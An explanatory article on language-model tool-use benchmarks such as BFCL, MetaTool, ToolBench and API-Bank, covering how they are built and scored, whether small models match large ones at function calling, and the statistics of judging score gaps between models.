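# Why tool-use benchmarks often fail to separate small and large language models

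## What a tool-use benchmark measures

Tool use, or function calling, is a language model's ability to operate other software. A language model by itself only produces text, but a surrounding program can read that text, run whichever function it names, and feed the result back to the model. With access to the right functions, a model can check a forecast, search a database or book a flight. Many of these functions are application programming interfaces (APIs), the entry points that one piece of software offers to others, and researchers use "tool", "function" and "API" more or less interchangeably.

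A tool-use benchmark is a fixed set of requests and a rule for scoring how a model handles them. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi et al., 2023) divides tool use into four stages: deciding whether a tool is needed, choosing one, supplying its inputs, and handling its output. Few benchmarks cover all four, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which stages it covers.

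### One call, right and wrong

The test harness, the software that runs the test, gives the model a request and a list of function descriptions. Suppose the request is "What will the weather be in Palo Alto tomorrow?", a variant of an example from Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, and the list holds three functions:

```
get_weather(city, day)            Forecast for a city on a given day
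get_air_quality(city, day)        Air-quality index for a city on a given day
find_restaurants(city, cuisine)   Restaurants in a city serving a given cuisine
```

The model should answer with a tool call: a structured piece of text that names a function and gives its arguments, the values the function needs in order to run. A common format is JSON, which is plain text with labelled fields. The correct call looks like this:

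```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto", "day": "tomorrow"}}
```

That is the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. Here is a call to the wrong function:

```
{"name": "get_air_quality", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto", "day": "tomorrow"}}
```

And here is a call to the right function with a wrong argument:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto", "day": "today"}}
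```

Both wrong calls are well formed and would run. The air-quality reading might look odd to the user, but the forecast for the wrong day would look fine.

A model can also fail by producing output that software can't run, typically an explanation with the call buried inside it. In *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) sorted several models' failures on a hundred weather requests into wrong function, wrong arguments and unusable output. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, failed on 19% of the requests. It never chose the wrong function; wrong arguments accounted for 14 points and unusable output for the other 5. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, failed on 93%, with 30 points from the wrong function and 63 from wrong arguments. The failure rates are long out of date, but the split is still useful because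 it shows that a test of function choice alone would have missed all of GPT-4's failures.

### The abilities under test

API selection means choosing which of the available functions to call, without filling in its arguments. Its difficulty depends heavily on the alternatives. Picking `get_weather` over `find_restaurants` is easy, but if the alternative is a second weather service with slightly different coverage, the model has to read carefully to tell them apart.

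The model must then fill in the call's arguments. Some can be copied from the request, like "Palo Alto", but others must be inferred. Xu and colleagues give the example of a small spreadsheet of meat prices with the instruction to change the price of beef to 10. The correct call must name cell C2, which the request doesn't mention, so the model has to work it out from the layout of the table. In longer tasks, an argument may also come from the output of an earlier call. *ShortcutsBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores those arguments separately from the ones the user supplies.

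Sometimes a model should not make a call. If the user asks the Palo Alto assistant for a share price, none of its three functions will help, and it should decline. If the user asks only "Will it rain tomorrow?", the assistant has the right function but needs to ask for the city. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model can choose correctly between calling, asking and admitting that the tools cannot answer. *RealControlBench* (2026) makes the same distinction, and expects the model to ask when an argument is missing and abstain when a function is missing. Its 3,109 open-ended decisions comprise 1,226 where the model should call, 873 where it should ask and 1,010 where it should abstain. A model that always makes a call would therefore get at most about 39% of the decisions right, but would lose no points for always calling on a benchmark where every request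 has a matching function.

Some requests need several calls. Liu and colleagues describe a user who wants the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris, which takes two parallel calls, in any order. To find and book a flight, the model has to search first and then use the flight number from the search in the booking call. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates single-turn tests, which check basic calling, from multi-turn tests, in which the model selects and sequences tools over a longer interaction. A single-turn test has one request that the model answers at once, while a multi-turn test has several requests or several rounds of calls, and an early mistake can make every later step fail.

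With hundreds or thousands of functions, the descriptions no longer fit into the model's input, so a search step has to find the plausible candidates first. Many systems use a separate program for this retrieval, so a retrieval score may reflect that program more than the language model.

Most benchmarks test only part of tool use. *SEAL* (Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2024) compared five collections of tool-use tasks and found that only one, the APIGen data, scored the content of the calls. MetaTool, for instance, scores whether a model chooses to use a tool and which one it picks, so a model that requests today's forecast when the user wanted tomorrow's loses no marks.

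### Functions, requests and gold answers

A tool-use benchmark needs functions for the model to call, requests that require them, and gold answers. The functions may come from a public marketplace, a company's plugin list or the benchmark builders' own programmers. The requests come from three kinds of source, and the choice of source considerably affects how hard the test is.

People can write the requests by hand. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave computer science students a handful of functions and asked them to imagine a request those functions could resolve, then write the correct call and the reply. Two annotators discussed each dialogue and two more checked it. Each dialogue cost about $8, and the team still threw out 21.5% of the 400 it commissioned.

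A language model can write the requests instead. The builder puts a function's description into a prompt and asks the model for requests that the function would satisfy. Li and colleagues produced their separate training set this way, with a chain of five prompted copies of ChatGPT. Each dialogue cost about 10 cents, one-eightieth of the price of a human-written one, which helps explain why generated requests became so common. To add variety, Huang and colleagues asked for different tones, emotions and levels of detail, and for requests built around particular keywords. They then had people check every result. Liu and colleagues, who were making training data, filtered theirs automatically. One program checked the format of each call, another ran it, and a second language model judged whether the outcome fitted the request.

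The third source is real use. Shen and colleagues collected 7,627 workflows that people had built and shared for Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. Each workflow is already a working sequence of actions, so it can serve as the gold answer. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the requests from these workflows, so their wording is synthetic even though they reflect real needs.

When two functions could satisfy the same request, a benchmark that accepts only one as the gold answer marks a model wrong for sensibly choosing the other. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by merging tools that do similar things, and splitting the requests of tools that do several things, until each single-tool request had exactly one correct label.

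### The early benchmarks

API-Bank has a small, hand-made test set of 73 working functions and 314 dialogues with 753 calls. It tests three levels of ability: calling a known function, searching for a function before calling it, and planning a chain of such searches and calls.

MetaTool draws on the names and descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins and contains about 21,000 requests, which ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote. It has a yes-or-no test of whether a request needs a tool, and four selection tests: choosing among similar tools, choosing for a particular kind of user, noticing that no listed tool is suitable, and choosing two tools at once. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) used 4,287 selection cases covering 199 tools.

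Two different datasets from 2023 share the name ToolBench. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced the larger one in *ToolLLM*. They gathered 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and had ChatGPT write requests for them and search for sequences of calls that worked. Because the live APIs change and a request may have many valid solutions, they set no fixed reference answers for the test requests. Instead, ChatGPT judges whether the model completed the task, and it agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time.

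The other ToolBench was built by Xu and colleagues and is unrelated to RapidAPI. It covers eight applications, including a weather service, a house search, Google Sheets and a simulated household, with between 2 and 108 functions each and roughly a hundred test cases per application. Li and colleagues list both datasets in one table as "ToolBench1" and "ToolBench2". Shen and colleagues use a clearer convention, calling the eight-application dataset "ToolBench" and the larger collection "ToolLLM". Kim and colleagues instead use "ToolBench" for the larger collection, so readers may need to check the dataset's size to tell which one a quoted "ToolBench score" refers to.

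The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) became the standard public ranking. Its first version had 2,000 test cases. *TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists BFCL's main categories as calling the only available function once, choosing among two to four functions, calling the same function several times, making several calls to several functions, and making no call when no function fits. According to the BFCL package page, later versions added user-contributed requests, conversations, web search and memory.

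### Three ways of scoring

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is best known for marking calls without running them. A program parses each call into its parts, which form an abstract syntax tree (AST). For the Palo Alto call, the tree has the function name at the top, two argument names below it and a value under each. AST matching compares this tree with the tree of the gold answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues chose this method because it scales easily to thousands of functions without anyone having to keep thousands of services running.

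*UniACE* (2026) spells out the strict scoring rules in a marking prompt modelled on BFCL's. If the user asks for the weather in London, Paris and Tokyo, a model that makes only two calls scores zero, as does one that adds a call to another function. Parallel calls can be in any order, but every argument in the gold answer must be present. Free-text values can mean the same thing in different words, so *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations, gives partial credit for text values that are close in meaning to the reference.

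Execution scoring runs the call and checks the result. Xu and colleagues used it for most of their eight applications so that a model could succeed without reproducing the gold answer exactly. For example, if a weather service accepts both "tomorrow" and tomorrow's date, either should count as correct. This method requires functions that work and keep giving the same results. Kim and colleagues found that many of the live APIs behind ToolLLM returned errors or inconsistent responses. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in API-Bank by recording the results of every search at one moment and hard-coding them into the functions. BFCL's first version used execution scoring for only about 15% of its cases, according to the breakdown in Haque and colleagues.

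State-based scoring suits tasks that change something. If a user wants to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday, the harness starts a simulated booking system in a known condition, lets the model make its calls, and checks whether the system ends up with a Thursday booking and no Tuesday one. The model can use any sequence of calls to get there. A pure look-up changes nothing, so comparing end states alone would give the same mark to the correct Palo Alto call, both wrong ones and no call at all. API-Bank combines elements of execution-based and state-based scoring. It counts a call as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotator's call and returns the same result. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses no real database. One language model infers the state of the system from the calls, and another judges whether the final state and the assistant's behaviour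 meet the requirements. This avoids the work of building a database, but the score then depends on both of those models being right.

### What parameter count has to do with it

A model's parameter count is the number of weights in its neural network, which are the numerical values set by training. These are different from a function's parameters, which are the slots that arguments fill. Any border between small and large models is a convention. A workable one counts models with up to about 10 billion parameters as small and reserves "large" for the strongest general models of their time, whose sizes developers often don't disclose.

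People expect larger models to be more capable because a network with more weights can store more facts and finer distinctions, and because developers who enlarge a model without changing its training recipe usually get a better one. Some tool-calling results support this. Haque and colleagues report overall BFCL accuracies of 45.8%, 55.5% and 62.0% for versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. (Their detailed tables attach some figures to different models than their summary table does, but accuracy still rises with size within the Qwen3 family.) Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had models write training examples. All three filters passed 84% of the examples from a model with 236 billion parameters, compared with 34% from one with 33 billion.

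Model size predicts scores less reliably across model families. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3, by far the largest of the older models they tried, could barely call functions, while two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters got about a fifth of their calls right. This is probably because both small models had been trained to follow instructions and the original GPT-3 had not.

On several of these benchmarks, small models score close to the strongest general models of their day, which few people would expect. Either small models are about as good at calling tools, or the benchmarks are too coarse to measure the difference.

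## The evidence that small models score almost as well

ShortcutsBench, by Shen and colleagues, states most plainly that small models score about as well as stronger ones. To argue for a new benchmark, its opening pages report that five inexpensive models got very similar scores on three existing benchmarks. Later papers tested more model sizes and scored whole function calls as well as the choice of function, and their results support only part of the claim.

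### Five models on three benchmarks

The three benchmarks were MetaTool, ToolLLM and ToolBench (the eight-application dataset of that name). Shen and colleagues picked ToolLLM for its large stock of real APIs and ToolBench for its long sequences of actions. All five models got the same prompt, which lists the available APIs and the actions taken so far. The models had to give the next call and its arguments, but the comparison counts only API selection, so wrong arguments don't lower a model's score.

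These accuracies are percentages, rounded to one decimal place. The number before "B" in a model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | MetaTool | ToolLLM | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.6 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.3 | 77.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.0 | 78.3 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.5 | 82.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.5 | 89.9 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that there is "almost no difference in accuracy" between models of varying intelligence. This fits the MetaTool column, where 4.2 points separate the best model from the worst and the smaller of Meta's two open Llama models beats the larger, but not the ToolLLM column, where the range is 11.6 points and scores roughly rise with size. The range on ToolBench is wider still, at 14.8 points, but it falls to 4.4 without Llama-3.2-3B.

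Small gaps near the top of the scale can also hide large differences in the number of mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B beats Qwen2.5-3B on all three benchmarks, by 3 to 5 points. That means about a third fewer errors on MetaTool and ToolBench, and about a fifth fewer on ToolLLM. The smaller Llama chooses the wrong API on 20.5% of the ToolBench selections, compared with 6.4% for the larger one. (The two Llamas belong to different releases, so size may not be the whole explanation.)

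A bigger problem is that the table has no large model. OpenAI sold GPT-4o-mini as a small model and has never published its size. Shen and colleagues class all five models as "less intelligent", and they list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro at $3.50. They ran Gemini-1.5-Pro and other strong models on ShortcutsBench, but not on the three older benchmarks.

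Their further conclusion, that the older benchmarks cannot accommodate more intelligent models, is therefore an inference from how little room for improvement is left. If a 3B model already scores 90%, a better one can gain at most 10 points. The inference is reasonable for MetaTool but weaker for ToolLLM, where the best of the five models still got 15.5% of its selections wrong.

The paper also does not report how many requests each model answered, which readers need to know to judge the ties. The full MetaTool dataset has 21,112 requests, ToolLLM has 12,657 and ToolBench has 2,726, but the models may have been tested on only a sample. A four-point gap could easily be due to chance on a hundred requests but would be reliable on twenty thousand.

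The other missing number is how many APIs the models had to choose from. ToolLLM has far too many APIs to fit in one prompt, so each request must have come with a shorter list. On ShortcutsBench, the list usually has at most 20. If the lists for the older benchmarks were much shorter, or full of functions unrelated to the request, high scores from 3B models would not be surprising.

This experiment shows that several cheap models choose functions about equally well on MetaTool, and that most of them do on ToolBench. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a later survey, makes a much stronger claim, that small models "frequently match or even surpass" larger ones in the reliability and speed of their function calling. This claim applies to small models that work with explicit function descriptions and a validator, a program that checks their calls. It doesn't cover small models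 working without a validator, and results on API selection don't show whether a small model can produce a complete, correct call, with or without one.

### The same family at different sizes

Comparing a Llama with a Qwen mixes the effect of size with the other differences between Meta's and Alibaba's models. Comparing several sizes from one family, on one test and under one protocol, isolates size better. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SimpleTool* with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus one newer Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned their own version of each model to make tool calling faster, but the figures below are for the baselines, which they list separately. These baselines appear to be Alibaba's standard instruction-following models, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

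The tests are BFCL's single-turn requests, excluding those that need parallel calls. "Non-Live" means 600 requests written by experts, "Live" means 1,311 contributed by users, and "Executable" means about 150 that the harness scores by running the call. Each cell gives the accuracy for the whole call, with the accuracy for the function name alone in brackets.

| Model | Non-Live | Live | Executable |
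|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.3 (98.3) | 49.9 (86.4) | 88.6 (96.6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.3 (98.3) | 67.4 (90.4) | 91.9 (98.0) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5 (99.7) | 73.0 (94.3) | 86.6 (96.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.7 (99.3) | 77.9 (94.5) | 94.6 (97.3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0 (99.7) | 75.4 (95.2) | 94.0 (99.3) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 (99.3) | 76.6 (95.9) | 94.0 (98.7) |

The bracketed Non-Live figures are the closest match here to the ShortcutsBench comparison, and they barely change with model size. The 14B model has 28 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model but selects the right function only one percentage point more often. Anyone who scored only API selection on these requests would conclude that size hardly matters.

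The result is very different when whole calls are scored, with the 14B model leading by almost 16 points. The 0.5B model names the right function but gets the arguments wrong on 20% of Non-Live requests, compared with about 5% for the 14B model. On Live requests, the figures are about 37% and 19%. Most of the difference between these models is in argument filling, which the ShortcutsBench comparison did not score.

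Still, extra size soon stops helping much. On the Non-Live requests, the 3B model scores only 1.5 points below the 14B model, a practical tie, even when whole calls are scored and not just API selection. Size helps for longer on the Live requests, which involve messier functions. There the 3B model scores 73.0%, the 7B model 75.4% and the 14B model 76.6%. In the larger Live subset, 16% of the samples have more than six parameters and one has 21, while no Non-Live sample has more than six. Even on the Live requests, Qwen3-4B scores highest, so a newer generation helped more than a tripling in size.

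The Executable column is hard to use because it covers so few requests. The 3B model scores two points below the 0.5B model, a difference of about three calls. More oddly, the 14B model has the lowest score of all on the paper's combination of three smaller benchmarks, 78.3% against 80.9% for the 0.5B model.

On Mobile Actions, a test of seven smartphone functions, the baseline models of 1.5B parameters and up score between 65.5% and 68.4%, and all the baselines name the right function only about 75% of the time. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, every size named the right function more than 99% of the time on the same test. The shared 75% probably came from the output format, or from how the harness split up requests for two actions, rather than from a limit on the models' ability, and equal scores with such a cause are almost no use for comparing model sizes.

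A second group, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), checked the upper part of this range with its own software. *AuditKIT* compares Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-14B to see what a user gets for the extra cost of running the larger model. The test used the first 100 questions from each of five single-turn BFCL categories. Four require calls, including parallel ones, and across those 400 questions the 7B model got 360 completely right and the 14B model got 361.

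In the fifth category, no available function fits, so the model should decline. The 7B model declined 59 times out of 100 and the 14B model 71 times. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so Arora and colleagues call the difference suggestive. This is the only one of the five categories in which doubling the model's size seemed to help much.

Both of these papers rely mainly on Qwen2.5, and other families behave differently. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) ran BFCL on pairs of models from three families, including Gemma, Google's open models. They were mainly interested in an Italian model, so the size comparison is a by-product. The last column shows how often each model correctly made no call when the functions offered didn't suit the request.

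| Model | Non-Live | Live | No suitable function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.5 | 63.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2 | 70.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.3 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8 | 74.5 | 70.4 |

The two Qwen3 models tie on every test, including BFCL's conversations. Both score only about 30% there, so easy questions cannot fully explain the ties. Haque and colleagues found that Qwen3's overall BFCL accuracy rose steadily from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It seems to level off at about 4 billion.

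The two Llama models tie on the Non-Live requests but differ by 7 points on the Live ones. Running only the expert-written Non-Live half of the test would have missed this gap. The two Gemma models differ on both halves, by 17.5 and 14.1 points, far more than the standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.5 points could explain. A single-turn test with AST matching can therefore separate small and large models if they differ in the skills it tests.

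The last column is consistent with the hint from Arora and colleagues. The larger Llama and the larger Gemma decline unsuitable requests more often than their smaller versions, by 21 and 23 points. The measure has a weakness, since a model that never makes a call gets full marks. One Italian 7B model scored 99.9% on it and zero on every other part of the test. But the larger Llama and Gemma are also at least as good as the smaller versions at making calls when they should, so they don't score well just by not making calls.

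These absolute scores are not directly comparable with those from Shi and colleagues. Qwen3-4B gets 93.7% on "Non-Live" in one paper and 83.2% in the other, partly because Sassella and colleagues include parallel calls and functions written for Java and JavaScript. They also used each model's built-in tool-calling format where it worked (Qwen) and plain prompting where that did better or was the only option (Llama and Gemma). They tested both models in each pair the same way, so comparisons within a pair are safer than comparisons across the table.

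*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) tested BgGPT, a family of Bulgarian language models, on function calling before and after fine-tuning for tool calls. Before fine-tuning, the 2.6B model scored 50.0%, the 9B model 78.3% and the 27B model 86.7%. Afterwards, they scored 78.8%, 86.7% and 87.5%, so the gap between the smallest and largest models shrank from nearly 37 percentage points to under 9.

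### Small models beside large ones

None of these family comparisons includes one of the strongest general models of its day. People who hear that small models match large ones probably imagine something larger than a 14B model. In *GenesisFunc*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested their own 8B model alongside a range of existing models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. They also used ACEBench, a 2025 tool-use benchmark with its own single-turn tasks. The table shows only the existing models, and a dash means that the paper gives no score.

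| Model | BFCL Non-Live | BFCL Live | ACEBench single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 70.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.6 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.9 | 81.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.2 | 76.9 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.5 | 76.8 | – |

The overall Live score given here for Llama-3.1-8B is 70.8%, but the paper gives 59.96, which would put the model more than ten points behind GPT-4o. The paper's figure is a plain average of four category scores, two of which come from categories with only 40 requests between them. The other models' overall scores weight each category by its number of requests, and the 70.8% is calculated the same way. This difference in averaging accounts for the ten-point gap. Sassella and colleagues measured 70.4% for the same model.

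Qwen3-8B scores within about a point of Gemini-2.5-Pro on both the Non-Live and Live halves of BFCL. This is the best evidence for the strong form of the claim, because the scores are for whole calls and Gemini-2.5-Pro was Google's flagship model in 2025. Size still makes some difference within model families. Llama-3.1-70B beats Llama-3.1-8B by 7 points on the Non-Live requests and 6 on the Live ones, and Qwen3-32B beats Qwen3-8B by 1 and 3 points.

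GPT-4o's scores are harder to trust as a measure of its ability. It finishes last on the Non-Live half and level with Llama-3.1-8B on the Live half. GPT-4o-mini, the budget version of the same model, beats it by 4 points on the Non-Live half and 6 on the Live half. Much of the Non-Live deficit comes from requests that need several calls to several functions, where GPT-4o scores 78.0% and GPT-4o-mini 90.5%. GPT-4o may really be worse at these requests, but it seems more likely that something about the form of its replies lowers its scores. If so, it would be misleading to conclude from BFCL that an 8B model is as capable as GPT-4o.

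The ACEBench column strengthens this suspicion. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B score almost the same on BFCL, but GPT-4o leads by 38 points on ACEBench's single-turn tasks. It also leads Qwen3-8B by 12.5 points there, though it trailed on BFCL. The same team tested the same models, and both tests consist of single requests, so the lack of a conversation can't explain why the BFCL scores are so close. The reason must be the particular requests and functions, the scoring, or what the models were trained on.

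Small and large models also get similar scores on tests where both are well below the maximum. On API-Bank, Xu, Deng and colleagues report 48.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 51.5% for GPT-4o and 55.6% for Qwen3-8B. At the hardest level, which tests planning, GPT-4o gets 35.2% and Qwen3-8B gets 42.8%. These scores are too low for a ceiling effect to explain why GPT-4o has no clear lead.

### The claim in its exact form

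On BFCL's expert-written single-turn requests, scored on whole calls, Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters come within 1.5 points of Qwen models two to five times their size, and the 8B model comes within a point of Gemini-2.5-Pro. When only the function name is scored, even a model with half a billion parameters does about as well as the larger ones. The gap is wider in the Llama and Gemma families, where the larger models lead by 7 and 17 points on the same kind of request. Small models also don't match large ones on every single-turn test, since ACEBench separates models that score alike on BFCL. The newest large model in these comparisons dates from 2025, so they don't show how the small models of late 2026 would compare with the strongest models.

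## When a gap between two scores means something

The 14B Qwen2.5 model beat the 3B model by 1.5 points on BFCL's 600 expert-written requests. The two models may be about equally good at such requests, or the larger one may be clearly better and 600 fairly easy requests may be too few to show it. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is true, but considering them together with the number of requests helps a lot.

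### What it means for a benchmark to discriminate

Discrimination is a benchmark's power to give reliably different scores to models that differ in ability. Two equally able models should get the same score, so a tie by itself is no evidence of a poor test. A difference is reliable if it would turn up again on a fresh set of similar items (an item is one scored question or request). Discrimination also depends on who takes the test, so a spelling test that separates eight-year-olds well will hardly separate university students.

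One common cause of poor discrimination is a ceiling effect, where the items are so easy that every model gets nearly all of them right and a better model has little room to score higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "saturated" for a benchmark whose top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. That maximum can be below 100%, for instance if some gold answers are wrong.

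When the top models tie well below the maximum score, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation. On LiveBench, a general benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found the same pattern in most writing benchmarks and in question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions. He argues that the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the expected answer, so no model can reliably give it. A tool-use request has the same defect if two functions would satisfy it equally well but the gold answer includes only one.

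A benchmark can separate models reliably without being valid, which means measuring what it is supposed to measure. For example, a function-calling test that mostly rewards tidy JSON could separate models very reliably and still be a bad test of function calling. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar problem. On four benchmarks that require free-text answers to match a label exactly, its scores had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those from HELM, another evaluation project, probably because the two projects' prompts led models to format their answers differently. Only three models appeared in both sets of scores, so the figure is rough, but it is still a reason not to read every reliable gap as a gap in ability.

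### The standard error of a gap

Every benchmark score is partly luck, because a different set of equally suitable items would have produced a slightly different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the items as a random sample from an infinite pool and estimates how much the score would vary between samples.

Suppose a model gets a random item right with probability p. Its score on that item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool:

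```
SE = √( p(1−p) / n )
```

For a gap between two models, A and B, the two variances add up. Luck in either score can widen the gap or narrow it, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't cancel the uncertainty:

```
SE(gap) = √( pA(1−pA)/n + pB(1−pB)/n )
```

If two models score 92% and 90% on 200 items, their variances per item are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The standard error of the gap is √((0.0736 + 0.09) / 200) = 0.0286, or 2.9 points. The 2-point gap is therefore 0.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large almost half the time.

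Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which two equally good models would reach only 5% of the time. For scores of 92% and 90%, that takes about 1,570 items. A test planned to detect a true 2-point gap needs more items, because the measured gap will fall below 2 points about half the time, and a test with 1,570 items would then miss it. Miller's planning formula replaces 1.96 with 2.80, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap and doubles the requirement to about 3,200 items.

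By this arithmetic, the 1.5-point gap between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B on BFCL's expert-written requests is one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Their 3.6-point gap on the 1,311 user-contributed requests is 2.1 standard errors, so it is probably real. When a table lists several models, chance produces a larger gap between the best and the worst than between two models picked in advance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that compare several models at once.

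The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they aren't. MGSM, a maths benchmark, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too. When Miller corrected for groups of related items, the standard error almost doubled on MGSM and tripled on DROP, which has many questions about each text. Tool-use benchmarks also have such groups. API-Bank's 753 calls come from 314 dialogues, and a model that misinterprets one function's description may fail every request that needs that function.

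Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula also usually gives error bars that are much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 20 out of 20 calls right, for example, p = 1 and the standard error is zero, even though the model could still fail on other calls. For larger evaluations, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines also report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

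### Comparing models item by item

Two models are nearly always tested on the same items, but the formula for the gap treats their scores as if they came from different tests, one of which may have been easier. Comparing the models item by item, which statisticians call pairing, removes that source of random error.

Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. Only the disagreements matter. On 200 items, scores of 92% and 90% mean 184 and 180 correct answers. Suppose the better model succeeds on 8 items that the other fails, and fails on 4 that the other gets right. If d is the share of items on which they disagree (here 12 out of 200, or 6%) and g is the gap, the standard error is:

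```
SE(paired) = √( (d − g²) / n )
```

This gives 1.7 points instead of 2.9, and the gap would be significant with about 570 items instead of 1,570. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 16.4% of the items, and the paired formula would give the same 2.9 points as the unpaired one. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that both models tend to fail the same items. Language models usually do, since their developers train them in similar ways on similar data.

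Two models can also disagree on too few items to show which is better. If the higher-scoring model wins on 4 items and loses on none, the formula puts the gap at two standard errors, which looks significant. But if the models were equally good, one of them would still win all four disagreements one time in eight.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates luck in the choice of items from luck in the model's answers. Most models generate text with some randomness, so a model can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging several answers per item reduces this second kind of luck. In Wang's example, where models solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the smallest gap an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

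Some researchers rerun a benchmark a few times and report the spread, which captures only the randomness in the answers because the items stay the same. A proper paired test needs the results for every item, and many tables of results give only totals. Wang's rule of thumb for readers who have only those totals is that, with one answer per item, the paired standard error of a gap is roughly the standard error of one model's own score. At 90% on 200 items, that is 2.1 points.

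### Why some items separate models and others don't

The number of items is only part of the story, because some items are far more useful than others for telling two models apart. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, describes how. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a test-taker gets an item right:

```
P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))
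```

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 50%. The parameter a is the item's discrimination. The larger a is, the more steeply P rises as θ passes b.

The table compares a weaker model (θ = 0) with a stronger one (θ = 1) on four items.

| Item | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (b = −3, a = 1) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
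| Well matched (b = 0.5, a = 1) | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| Very hard (b = 4, a = 1) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| Well matched but weakly discriminating (b = 0.5, a = 0.2) | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5.0 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. On a test made up entirely of the very easy items, the models would score almost the same, and an unpaired comparison would need about 280 items for the expected gap to reach significance, compared with 30 of the well-matched items. Very hard items separate the models as poorly as very easy ones, because both models then score near the bottom of the scale.

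A steep item separates models even better, but only when their abilities are near its difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. Such an item would separate the two models by 55 points at a difficulty of 0.5, but at a difficulty of −3 both would get it right more than 99.9% of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this by treating the items closest to a model's estimated ability as the most informative.

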